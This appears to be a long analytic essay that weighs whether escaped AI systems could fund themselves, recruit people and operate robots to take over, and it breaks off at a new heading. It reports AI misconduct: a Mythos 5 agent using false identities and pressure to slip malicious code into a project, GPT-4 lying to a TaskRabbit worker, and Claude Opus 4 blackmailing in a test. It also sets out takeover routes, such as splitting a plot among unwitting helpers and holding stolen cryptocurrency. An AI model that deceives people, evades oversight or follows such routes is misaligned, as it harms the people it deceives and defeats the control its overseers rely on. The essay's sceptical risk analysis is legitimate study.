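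Newer models have taken a different test of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks with checkable results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. We can't compare these scores directly with those on the Remote Labor Index, but they make it hard to argue that AI will remain unable to earn money for long.

It's much less clear that a large population could earn a living this way. The professionals in the Remote Labor Index earned about $21 an hour, or $42,000 for a full working year. A million AI workers earning that much would need $42 billion a year from clients, but clients spent only about $4 billion on Upwork in 2024. Many other places offer remote work, but a million new workers would push down their own pay, and 300 million would push it down much further.

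Freelancers may already be under pressure to charge less. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Freelancers' prices became a better predictor of who got hired, while their reviews and work history became less useful. An AI worker with no reputation would therefore find it easier to get its first job, but would have to charge less.

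### Running a business

An AI agent could start a business instead of looking for work. Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs tested this with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude model. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

Claudius did better with newer models, more tools and a rule to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. By December 2025, few weeks ended in a loss. But Claudius was still easy to fool. Employees convinced it that a colleague had won an election to become its chief executive, and it offered someone a security job at less than the minimum wage.

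Anthropic had also given Claudius an AI manager to keep it disciplined. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also supported a plan to trade onion futures, until an employee pointed out that US law forbids this. Anthropic notes that the manager and Claudius shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same model. This weakens the idea that a million copies could run a business safely by checking one another's work.

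Andon Labs then tried a real shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, another agent that runs on Claude, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an article by an SFGate reporter, who found that about $60,000 of the money was left five months after the project began and that sales were far below the cost of running the AI. The New York Times reported a larger loss, $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

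Luna was also a poor manager. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people reminded it of a staff policy it had written. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store".

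These results don't show that AI can't make a profit. A human manager might have lost money too, since five months' rent on the shop comes to $37,500, and Andon Labs set it up to learn about AI rather than to make money. A café in Stockholm run by another of its agents had a busy first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), although some customers probably came out of curiosity. An AI system that could choose its own business would probably sell something online rather than run a gift shop, because it wouldn't have to pay rent or clerks.

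But being easy to fool would be a problem in any business. Wall Street Journal reporters once talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away all its stock. Criminals would have more reason to try this than reporters do, and an AI hiding from its owner couldn't go to the police.

### The North Korean precedent

North Korea has already shown that a hidden workforce can earn a lot of money over the internet. Thousands of its programmers have taken remote jobs with foreign companies under false names. UN investigators estimated in 2024 that this brought in between $250 million and $600 million a year.

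The programmers needed helpers in the countries where they claimed to live. One helper, Christina Chapman, kept employers' laptops in her house in Arizona so that the programmers seemed to be in the United States. With her help, they used the identities of 68 Americans to get work at 309 US companies and earned more than $17 million in about three years. The FBI found over 90 laptops when it searched her home in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Two other American helpers took employers' drug tests in the programmers' place.

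Employers sometimes caught the workers much sooner. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a programmer who had passed a background check and four video interviews. His new laptop started loading malware when it arrived, and the company's security team cut it off within half an hour. He might have gone undetected for much longer if he had only done the work he was hired to do.

AI can already do part of this work. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to pass interviews and do their jobs, and that many seemed unable to write code or even communicate professionally without it. An AI system working for itself could replace the programmer in this scheme, but it would still need someone like Chapman, and it would have no government to protect it. A North Korean programmer who is fired can apply somewhere else, but a company that learns what copies of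 its AI system are doing can shut them all down, unless they're running on someone else's computers.

The amounts are large for a criminal scheme, but they would fund far fewer AIs than Karnofsky's argument assumes. At GPT-5's 2025 prices, $600 million would buy as much AI work as 30,000 to 300,000 people do in a year. That's enough to support a dangerous organization, but it's at most a thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million copies. To get the money, the AIs would have to match the largest known scheme of this kind without anyone stopping them.

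### Getting rich by trading

Trading looks more promising than freelancing because a trader doesn't need to please clients and can make millions from one good decision. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which relies on computer models, earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $1 million would grow to $1 billion in about 14 years.

But Medallion doesn't keep growing at that rate. Renaissance limits it to roughly $10 billion and pays out the profits, because its trades stop making money when they get too big. Buying a cheap share raises its price, so the more the fund buys, the less it makes on each share.

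More traders make this problem worse. Suppose a share is worth $10 more than its price, every 100,000 shares that traders buy raise the price by $1, and all of them pay the final price. A single trader does best by buying 500,000 shares, for a profit of $5 a share, or $2.5 million. If several copies spot the same opportunity and each trades for itself, they bid the price up against one another. With n copies, their total profit as a share of what one copy could make is:

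4n ÷ (n + 1)²

If 100 copies pursued the same opportunity without coordinating, together they would make about $98,000, or less than $1,000 each. That total is about 4% of the $2.5 million one copy could make alone. If they coordinated, they could make the full $2.5 million, but no more. Extra copies therefore help only by finding other opportunities, and copies of one model would probably often find the same ones.

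Real markets show the same effect. The economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 patterns that academics had used to predict share returns. Returns from trading on these patterns were 58% lower after publication, although up to 26 percentage points of that drop could be because some of the patterns were flukes. Presumably investors read the papers and traded on the patterns.

Even taking all the profits from one type of trading might not bring AI systems enough money. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill estimated that races to trade on out-of-date share prices are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide. At GPT-5's prices, that would pay for AI to do the work of 250,000 to 2.5 million people, but specialist firms with very fast equipment already compete for these profits.

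It's also not clear that current AI is good at trading. In late 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After about two weeks, four of the six had lost money, and GPT-5 had lost more than half of its $10,000. Two weeks is too short to measure skill, and newer models may be better. A few very good AI traders could become rich, but it's much less plausible that a huge population of them all could, because someone has to take the losing side of their trades, and people who keep losing usually stop.

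### Stealing it

A thief can get a billion dollars in a day, much faster than by working, but keeping the money is often harder than stealing it.

In February 2016, hackers sent payment orders for about $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. Five of the orders, totaling $101 million, went through. A bank handling one of them noticed a misspelled name and stopped $20 million on its way to Sri Lanka. The other $81 million, less than 9% of what the thieves tried to take, reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

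This was partly luck. Some of the orders attracted attention because a bank branch's address contained the word "Jupiter", which was also on a sanctions list for an unrelated reason. But the money had to pass through several banks to reach the thieves, and at each one someone had another chance to notice the theft.

Nine years later, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit's staff had approved what looked like a routine transfer, and no bank was involved that could have delayed it. Within about ten days, the hackers had converted most of the money into other cryptocurrencies.

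Anyone can trace cryptocurrency on a public ledger, and exchanges can freeze it if it reaches them. Even so, two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money but had frozen less than 4%.

The Bybit theft is a much more worrying precedent for AI than the Bangladesh one. An AI system doesn't need a bank account to hold cryptocurrency, and at GPT-5's prices, $1.5 billion would buy AI work equal to that of 75,000 to 750,000 people for a year. But the system would have to spend the money on computing. Small hosting companies may accept cryptocurrency without asking many questions, but a company that rents out tens of thousands of advanced chips usually wants to know who its customer is. North Korea also has a government, an army and a network of money launderers, which an escaped AI system would have to find or replace.

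AI agents have begun to show some of the skills needed for theft. In December 2025 Anthropic described tests on simulated copies of blockchains, in which agents looked for flaws in programs that hold cryptocurrency. They searched 2,849 recent programs with no known flaws and found two flaws, worth $3,694 altogether. Running GPT-5 on all the programs cost $3,476, so the search barely paid for itself. In the year since, agents have become better at hacking and cheaper to run, but the programs' owners can use the same agents to find the flaws first.

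More AI copies can look for more security flaws, but they help less with theft than their number suggests, because every successful theft warns the other targets. A few big thefts also matter more than many small ones. North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the analysis company Chainalysis, and about three quarters of that came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit.

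### Disrupting financial systems

AI systems might also attack the financial system to cause damage, perhaps to distract governments or weaken a country before a larger attack. Ordinary trading programs have already disrupted markets by accident.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. During this "flash crash", an investment firm was using a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are agreements to trade at a set price later. The program adjusted its selling to the volume of trading, but ignored price and time. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. Some shares fell to a cent.

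An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange ended the fall in futures by pausing trading for five seconds. Prices began to rise when trading resumed. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from normal, and regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares.

In August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, where old code started sending orders by mistake. In 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of orders and lost over $460 million. Exchanges canceled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the losses. Investors rescued the firm within days, and a competitor later bought it.

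Both accidents disrupted trading for less than an hour, and neither did lasting damage to the financial system. In the flash crash, exchanges could stop the machines and undo many of the trades. Knight itself bore most of the losses from its accident. That's encouraging, but in neither case was anyone trying to get around the safeguards.

A deliberate attack on payments or records would be harder to undo, because canceling a trade is easy when everyone agrees about what happened but not when an attacker has changed the records. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculated in 2020 that a cyberattack stopping any one of the five most active US banks from making payments would seriously affect 38% of the banking network on average, because other banks would be waiting for the money.

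Banks have crude alternatives when their electronic systems fail. In November 2023 a ransomware attack cut off ICBC Financial Services, a US brokerage owned by China's largest bank, from the system it used to settle trades in US government bonds. Staff sent the settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick, which wouldn't work if every bank had to do it at once.

Official bodies have become more worried about attacks and trading. The International Monetary Fund reported in April 2024 that nearly a fifth of cyber incidents over the previous two decades had affected financial firms. None had caused a crisis across the financial system, but the IMF warned that a severe one could. Later that year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, warned that AI could make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging. These assessments came before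 OpenAI put any model in its top category for cybersecurity risk, so they may understate the danger from attacks.

The Financial Stability Board was also concerned that many firms would use the same few AI models. If the models react to news in the same way, they might all sell at once. In October 2024, the IMF recommended that regulators consider new trading halts for markets where AI makes many of the decisions. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that an AI trader might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act to make one more likely, even if nobody intended this.

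Some experimental evidence supports the worry that AI traders could act together. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji ran simulated markets in which simple AI traders learned by trial and error. Without exchanging any messages, the traders learned to hold back from competing with one another and made larger profits as a result. This partly answers the objection that copies would compete away their own profits. But the simulated markets were much simpler than real ones, and even perfect cooperation wouldn't increase the amount of money available.

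A financial attack could cause serious harm, but it's much harder to see how it could end civilization by itself. Governments can close markets, guarantee deposits and create money, and they have done so in much worse conditions. The New York Stock Exchange closed for over four months at the start of the First World War, and President Roosevelt closed every US bank for about a week in 1933. People still had their farms, factories and power stations. An attack that also cut off electricity would be much worse, because modern banks can't do much without it.

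### What would show that an AI population can finance itself

The most useful evidence would be a business that AI agents ran for at least a year, with ordinary customers and published accounts. It would have to pay all its own costs, including computing at market prices. It could hire people for physical jobs, but they couldn't rescue the agents from bad decisions. No trial so far comes close to meeting these conditions.

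One profitable business wouldn't show that a large population of AI copies could support itself. Suppose 1,000 copies cost $2 million a year to run and earn $10 million. If earnings grow in proportion to the number of copies, the population can keep expanding. But if copies compete for the same customers, earnings might only double each time the number of copies quadruples. In that case, an extra copy would stop paying for itself at about 6,250 copies, and at 25,000 the population would make no profit. Researchers could test which case is more realistic by running a successful agent business with 10 copies, then 100, then 1,000, and measuring how profit per copy changes.

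Researchers would need to test separately whether AI agents can earn money secretly. With permission from banks and employers, they could measure how often agents get through identity checks, how long they keep a job and how much human help they need. For theft, the amount spent on computing would be more informative than the amount stolen. Finding even a few large server accounts that AI agents had opened and paid for without their owners' knowledge would be better evidence for Karnofsky's scenario than another billion-dollar theft by North Korea.

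## Getting people to do physical work for AI

An AI system with a billion dollars still can't carry a parcel across the street. It would need a human operator to do that, and it could try to get one in several ways:

- It could pay someone openly. It would need money and a way to check the work, and it would fail if people refused to do the job for an AI system or took the money and did nothing.
- It could hide who is asking or what the work is for, which works until somebody checks the story.
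- It could persuade people that the work is worth doing. They would have to listen for long enough, and they might change their minds before they acted.
- It could rely on people who have grown attached to it. Attachment usually takes a lot of contact, through a product that the AI's owner can change or withdraw.
- It could threaten people, if it knew something they were afraid of, such as a secret coming out. They might go to the police instead of obeying.

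Honest pay is probably enough for ordinary errands. An AI system would need the other methods mainly for work that people would refuse if they understood it.

### Agents as employers

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a team that later became METR tested whether the model could get a stranger to help it. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether they were talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the browser on the model's instructions, so the test showed that GPT-4 could invent a useful lie, but not that it could hire anyone by itself.

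AI agents can now hire people directly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that hires people gains all of their physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects, and could use those abilities to commit crimes. On the website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, an agent can post a job involving physical work through an interface built for software, and people apply. The site holds the payment until whoever posted the job approves proof that it is done.

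Far more people signed up than found work. Within two weeks the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on 20 February, or one for about every 1,800 workers. The site marked 37 of the listings as completed, but it recorded no worker as filling 35 of those jobs. Some people may have worked without the site recording it. For one listing, one of the researchers followed an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

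More listings appeared later. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. The people or agents who posted the listings had already canceled 531 of them. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 378 required some physical action. These are counts of requests, not of finished work. In December 2026, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number of completed jobs.

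It's also unclear how many of the employers were AI agents. In February, about a third of the listings came through connections meant for software, but a person can use those too. In May, 72 of the 779 tasks came from accounts labeled as agents or bots, and those accounts used only 20 names.

The agents seem to have been bad employers. In San Francisco, a $40 job to collect a package from a post office attracted 30 applications, but nobody had done it after two days, according to Futurism's *Meat Space*. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He also took a taxi to pick up flyers, but his contact changed the meeting place during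 the ride, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived.

So people were willing to do the work, but competent management was missing. Agents will probably get better at managing people. But someone who signs up to deliver flowers for a chatbot may do it out of curiosity, and we can't assume the same person would do something risky.

A few of the jobs suggest what better agents could arrange. Mehta and Deshkumar found that an agent account had posted a job to hand a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another job was to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person. Workers couldn't tell whether they would be working for a person or an AI agent, because the site labeled 300 of the 303 employers as human, including every account that connected through software.

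Some of the requests were obviously dishonest, such as paying people to create email accounts in bulk. The researchers wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 listings, only one of them by mistake. A marketplace could easily block crude requests this way, but rules like these wouldn't catch a job that looked harmless.

### Crowds and admirers

People sometimes act on what an AI system writes without getting paid. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a 2024 Halloween parade in Dublin that didn't exist. A website whose owner used AI to help write its listings had announced it, and a crowd filled part of the city center until the police told everyone to go home. But people often believe advertisements, Dublin had held real Halloween parades in earlier years, and going to one takes a family only an evening.

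The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also mentions AI models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. This was probably the event that agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, organized in a San Francisco park in June 2025. Twenty-three people came, and the agents needed a human volunteer to run it.

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o had a stronger motive. When OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

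Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPT-4o wasn't even trying to gather supporters, and they ask what a smarter system could do if it tried. It could probably do a lot more, but it would have to appeal to people in conversations that its owner can read, and the owner could switch it off, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Persuading strangers

Lee doubted that an AI system could recruit many people through text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since tested how well AI persuades people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first, each participant rated a British political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

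The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers later tested professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI systems did.

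The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Many of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching and were still 4.1 points behind. But when the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, they did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

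Lee may still be right that talking in person works better. Canvassers usually meet people face to face, and here they had to type.

In the last experiment, participants had earned a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

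This is good evidence that AI can get people to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, but weak evidence that it could recruit them for something dangerous. The most a participant could lose was £1 that they had just received. Giving to a well-known charity is legal and most people admire it, so donors didn't risk prison or need to hide what they had done from their families.

Most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers also came from larger gifts. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. A recruiter for a crime mostly needs to persuade people to act who otherwise wouldn't, and the AI's advantage was smaller there.

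A dangerous job also requires people to stay persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points after five to ten months. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on whether people gave again. A recruiter could keep talking to people, but that would also give them more time to notice something wrong or tell a friend.

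Large numbers of AI copies could make up for weak persuasion. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to help with a crime, and one in 1,000 would report the request to the police. If AI copies asked a million people, they would get about 100 recruits and 1,000 police reports. They would do much better if they could tell in advance who was likely to agree, as human recruiters try to.

### Pressure under false names

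In July 2026 some agents tried to manipulate people who hadn't volunteered for an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given the agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It left them connected to the internet and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to find out how much the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

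One Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a program hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent created false identities and proposed a change that contained malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student, noticed the code and warned the program's maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent then altered the code, claimed it had left the malicious part in by accident, and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. It also used a second account to vouch for the one that had proposed the change.

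Demir didn't know he was arguing with software, and he began to doubt himself when the second account appeared. He ran the code on an isolated system and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer refused the change. The agent had also emailed the maintainer and another developer, and some of the emails included malicious downloads. AISI found no evidence that any of this did real harm.

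This is stronger evidence than the TaskRabbit exchange because nobody had suggested that the agent deceive anyone, and it kept the deception going after someone challenged it. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that human vigilance stopped them rather than a technical barrier. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

The attempt failed because somebody checked. Programmers can safely run suspicious code before accepting it, and many projects require someone to review every change. A courier carrying a sealed parcel has no such routine and may not suspect anything.

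There is much less evidence about threats. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs of one artificial test, after learning that he was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The test shows that a model may make a threat, but not whether a real person would give in or call the police.

### The saboteurs Russia hired online

Russian intelligence services have recruited strangers over the internet to carry out sabotage in Europe. Their recruiters often use the messaging app Telegram and may never meet the people they hire. An AI system could write the same kind of recruiting messages.

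The jobs often start small. In December 2023 a Polish court convicted 14 people of belonging to a spy ring that worked for Russia. Some had begun by painting graffiti for a few dollars each time. Members later hid cameras along railway lines that carried supplies to Ukraine, and the ring planned to derail a train.

Larger jobs pay more, but little relative to the risk. A Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in May 2024 after recruiters promised him €10,000 and a used BMW. A Lithuanian court sentenced him to more than three years in prison.

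In March 2024, a group of men burned a London warehouse that held goods bound for Ukraine, doing about £1 million of damage. Their organizer, Dylan Earl, had contacted Russia's Wagner Group through Telegram and recruited the men who started the fire. One of them livestreamed it on his phone. Earl's contact then complained that he had acted without approval and refused to pay him for it. Earl was sentenced to 17 years in October 2025, and five other men also went to prison.

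Recruits can be careless and still do serious damage. Setting fire to a building takes little skill, and the people giving the orders don't much care whether the police catch the arsonist. Keeping power stations running would require far more skilled and reliable people, even if an AI system directed them through earpieces.

We don't know what share of the saboteurs get caught. Polish officials said in November 2025 that they had detained 55 people suspected of working for Russia. That same month, two men whom Poland accused of blowing up a railway track escaped to Belarus. We also don't know how many fires the police have mistaken for accidents.

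The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organization, counted 34 Russian attacks in Europe in 2024, up from 12 the year before. The attacks caused fear and expense, but they didn't bring down a government or stop Europe from arming Ukraine. An AI system with many more recruiters might organize thousands of attacks instead of dozens. But governments would respond much more strongly, and arson alone wouldn't be enough for a population of AIs to take over.

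Russia's officers also have the protection of a government that won't hand them over, which an escaped AI system would lack. The police can arrest recruit after recruit without reaching the officers in charge.

### Whether accomplices would give the plan away

The usual objection is that human operators are a weak point. They talk to friends, lose their nerve, make mistakes and leave a trail of payments. An AI system would leave a longer trail because it can't inspect the work in person and has to ask for proof, as the employers on RentAHuman do. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the tasks required photographs, 31% proof of identity and 27% video. If the job were a crime, these records would be useful evidence for the police.

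But the helpers may not know there is anything to report. One person might rent a garage, another might pick up a delivery and a third might install a shelf, without any of them seeing the whole plan. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see only the description of their task, not its purpose.

Tricking people into doing harmful work has succeeded in at least one murder. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. They said they thought they were playing a prank for a television show. He died soon afterwards, and both women eventually went free after prosecutors dropped the murder charges. But a government had made the poison, and its agents had met the women and paid them for practice pranks. Malaysian police identified several North Korean suspects within days, although most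 had already left the country.

In a more recent example, parcels caught fire at European delivery depots in July 2024, and investigators blamed Russian military intelligence. German officials said one of the parcels could have brought down a plane if it had caught fire in the air. Different people prepared, moved and posted the parcels, and at least one suspect has said he didn't know what was inside. But dividing the work didn't keep the operation secret, and by September 2025 prosecutors in Lithuania had named 15 suspects.

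Dividing a plan into small pieces also means that more people have to do their part correctly. Suppose a plan needs 20 jobs, each of which a hired stranger completes 90% of the time. The chance that all 20 succeed is:

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If the AI system hires two people for each job and needs only one of them to succeed, each job succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance that the whole plan succeeds rises to 82%. But 40 people might now notice something. If each has a 2% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one goes rises from 33% to 55%. This assumes that the helpers act independently and that one report is enough to expose the plan, but the police might ignore a vague report about a strange delivery.

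Some jobs are also hard to disguise. A driver can carry fuel without knowing what it is for, but someone who pours it through a warehouse door at midnight knows the job isn't legitimate. The argument that AI systems could use unwitting workers is therefore stronger for preparations than for the attack itself, unless a machine can carry out the last step.

AI has one advantage over human criminals. A crime boss needs lieutenants who understand the plan, and they can testify against him. An AI could use copies of itself instead, so no human helper would need to know the plan. But investigators might still learn it from the copies' records, as they did after the Hugging Face attack.

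### How to find out

RentAHuman and its competitors could publish how many physical jobs people complete for AI agents, and how often the agents manage this without another person intervening. Even 10,000 completed deliveries in a month would be more informative than a million profiles. But most of those jobs would be legal, so the figures would show whether agents can manage people but not whether people would help them commit crimes.

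To test whether an AI could keep a plot secret from the people it hires, researchers could have an agent hire strangers for a harmless project that looks suspicious as a whole. They could divide the work among 5, 20 or 100 people, put the same clues in some of the jobs, and count how many workers ask questions, quit or report the project. If larger groups almost always produced a report, the argument that an AI could hide a plot by splitting it into harmless-looking jobs would look weak. If most workers finished their jobs without asking anything, the police couldn't rely on accomplices to expose a plot.

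Persuasion researchers could test bigger requests without asking anyone to do anything dangerous. They could ask participants to give away £50 of their own money, spend a Saturday on a tedious errand, or keep a promise made three weeks earlier. If the AI's advantage over canvassers disappeared as the requests got bigger, we could infer little about recruitment from the result with the £1 bonus.

Police records could provide stronger evidence than any of these experiments. When investigators trace an arsonist's Telegram contact, they usually look for an intelligence officer or a gang. If they ever found that an AI agent had chosen the target and hired the arsonist without a person's instructions, they would have a real case of an AI recruiting someone for dangerous work.

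## Operating robots from a distance

An AI system that can't rely on a hired courier could send a robot instead. Software can steer a robot over a network much as a person can, so the robot and the system controlling it could be on different continents. How much physical power this would give a hostile AI population depends on which robots exist and how well software can control them.

### The control loop

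A teleoperated robot sends data from its cameras and other sensors to a controller, which may be a person or an AI system. The controller decides what the robot should do and sends back a command. The robot moves, its sensors record the result, and the process repeats.

A remotely operated robot's surroundings keep changing before it responds to what its camera recorded. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 meters a second, so if its brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the camera records a pedestrian, the car has travelled about 4 meters in that time.

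Some delay is unavoidable. Light in a fiber-optic cable takes about 0.17 seconds to get from London to Sydney and back, and real networks are slower. People can do delicate work with delays of this size. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg by controlling a robot with a delay of about 0.16 seconds. However, they had a reserved high-speed line, and other surgeons stood beside the patient in case something went wrong.

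Longer delays change how people work. In experiments at MIT in the 1960s, William Ferrell found that operators made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. For someone who works this way, a task takes roughly:

n × (m + d)

Here n is the number of movements, m is the time each one takes, and d is the delay. A task with 40 movements of half a second each takes 28 seconds with a 0.2-second delay and three minutes with a 4-second delay.

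A large AI model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each command, at 50 tokens a second, adds a four-second delay by itself. That would be fine for sending a delivery robot down a corridor but too slow for catching a falling cup. Running a million copies wouldn't shorten the delay, because each movement depends on the result of the one before.

If the connection fails completely, a wheeled robot can usually stop safely, but a walking robot has to keep its balance or it falls over, possibly onto someone. Robots therefore make the fastest adjustments on board. A robot dog's own computer adjusts its legs many times a second, so a distant controller only has to tell it where to go.

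Google DeepMind divided the work in a similar way in Gemini Robotics, a model it announced in March 2025 for controlling robot arms. The large part of the model runs in a data center and responds in under 0.16 seconds, while a smaller part on the robot produces 50 motor commands a second. A few months later DeepMind released a version that runs entirely on the robot. Cutting the connection wouldn't necessarily stop such a robot if it already had harmful instructions.

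Driverless cars also do nearly all their own driving, but they sometimes ask remote staff for help. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do that the answers came late, and some cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. A large number of AI copies would help in such a case, because a different copy could answer each car.

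### Robots in use

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics. A typical one is an arm that stands in one place and repeats a task such as welding car bodies. It may be strong enough to kill, but only someone within its reach. It can't make anything unless people or other machines bring it parts. These robots usually connect to a factory's internal network, which an attacker would have to break into first.

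Other robots move around. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics, according to IFR. Amazon already had more than 750,000 robots in its warehouses by 2024, according to *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025). Many are flat, wheeled machines that carry shelves. An AI system that took over Amazon's software could stop a lot of deliveries, but it couldn't make those machines climb stairs or open doors.

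Humanoid robots could in principle use the doors, stairs and tools that people use. Nobody knows exactly how many there are. The research company IDC counted about 18,000 shipments in 2025, according to CGTN (2026). Its competitor Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates from 19,100 to over 30,000. Even the lowest estimate is higher than IDC's figure for all of 2025.

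Many of these humanoids don't do useful work. IFR counted only about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, says buyers wanted many of them for research or for producing training data (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, The Straits Times). Carmakers were testing fewer than a hundred in each plant.

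Many humanoid robots are also small. AgiBot, the market leader, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, but only 1,300 were full-size, by IDC's count. The G1, a popular model from its Chinese rival Unitree, is about 1.3 meters tall, lifts 2 or 3 kg with one arm and runs for about two hours on a battery. A controller elsewhere can reach a robot like this over Wi-Fi if the owner has connected it to the internet.

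Driverless cars are much more dangerous, since they weigh around two tons and travel fast. At the end of 2025, Waymo had about 3,000 and the Chinese operators Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide each had around 1,000, and these fleets have probably grown since. The cars stay in contact with their operators, but Waymo's remote staff normally advise a car rather than steer it, so an attacker would probably have to change the software in the car.

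There are also a few thousand sidewalk delivery robots. Starship, one of the largest operators, had about 2,700 in late 2025. Its robot is a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour, and remote staff can take over when it gets stuck. It can carry a parcel across a campus, but somebody has to load and unload it.

### Breaking into robots

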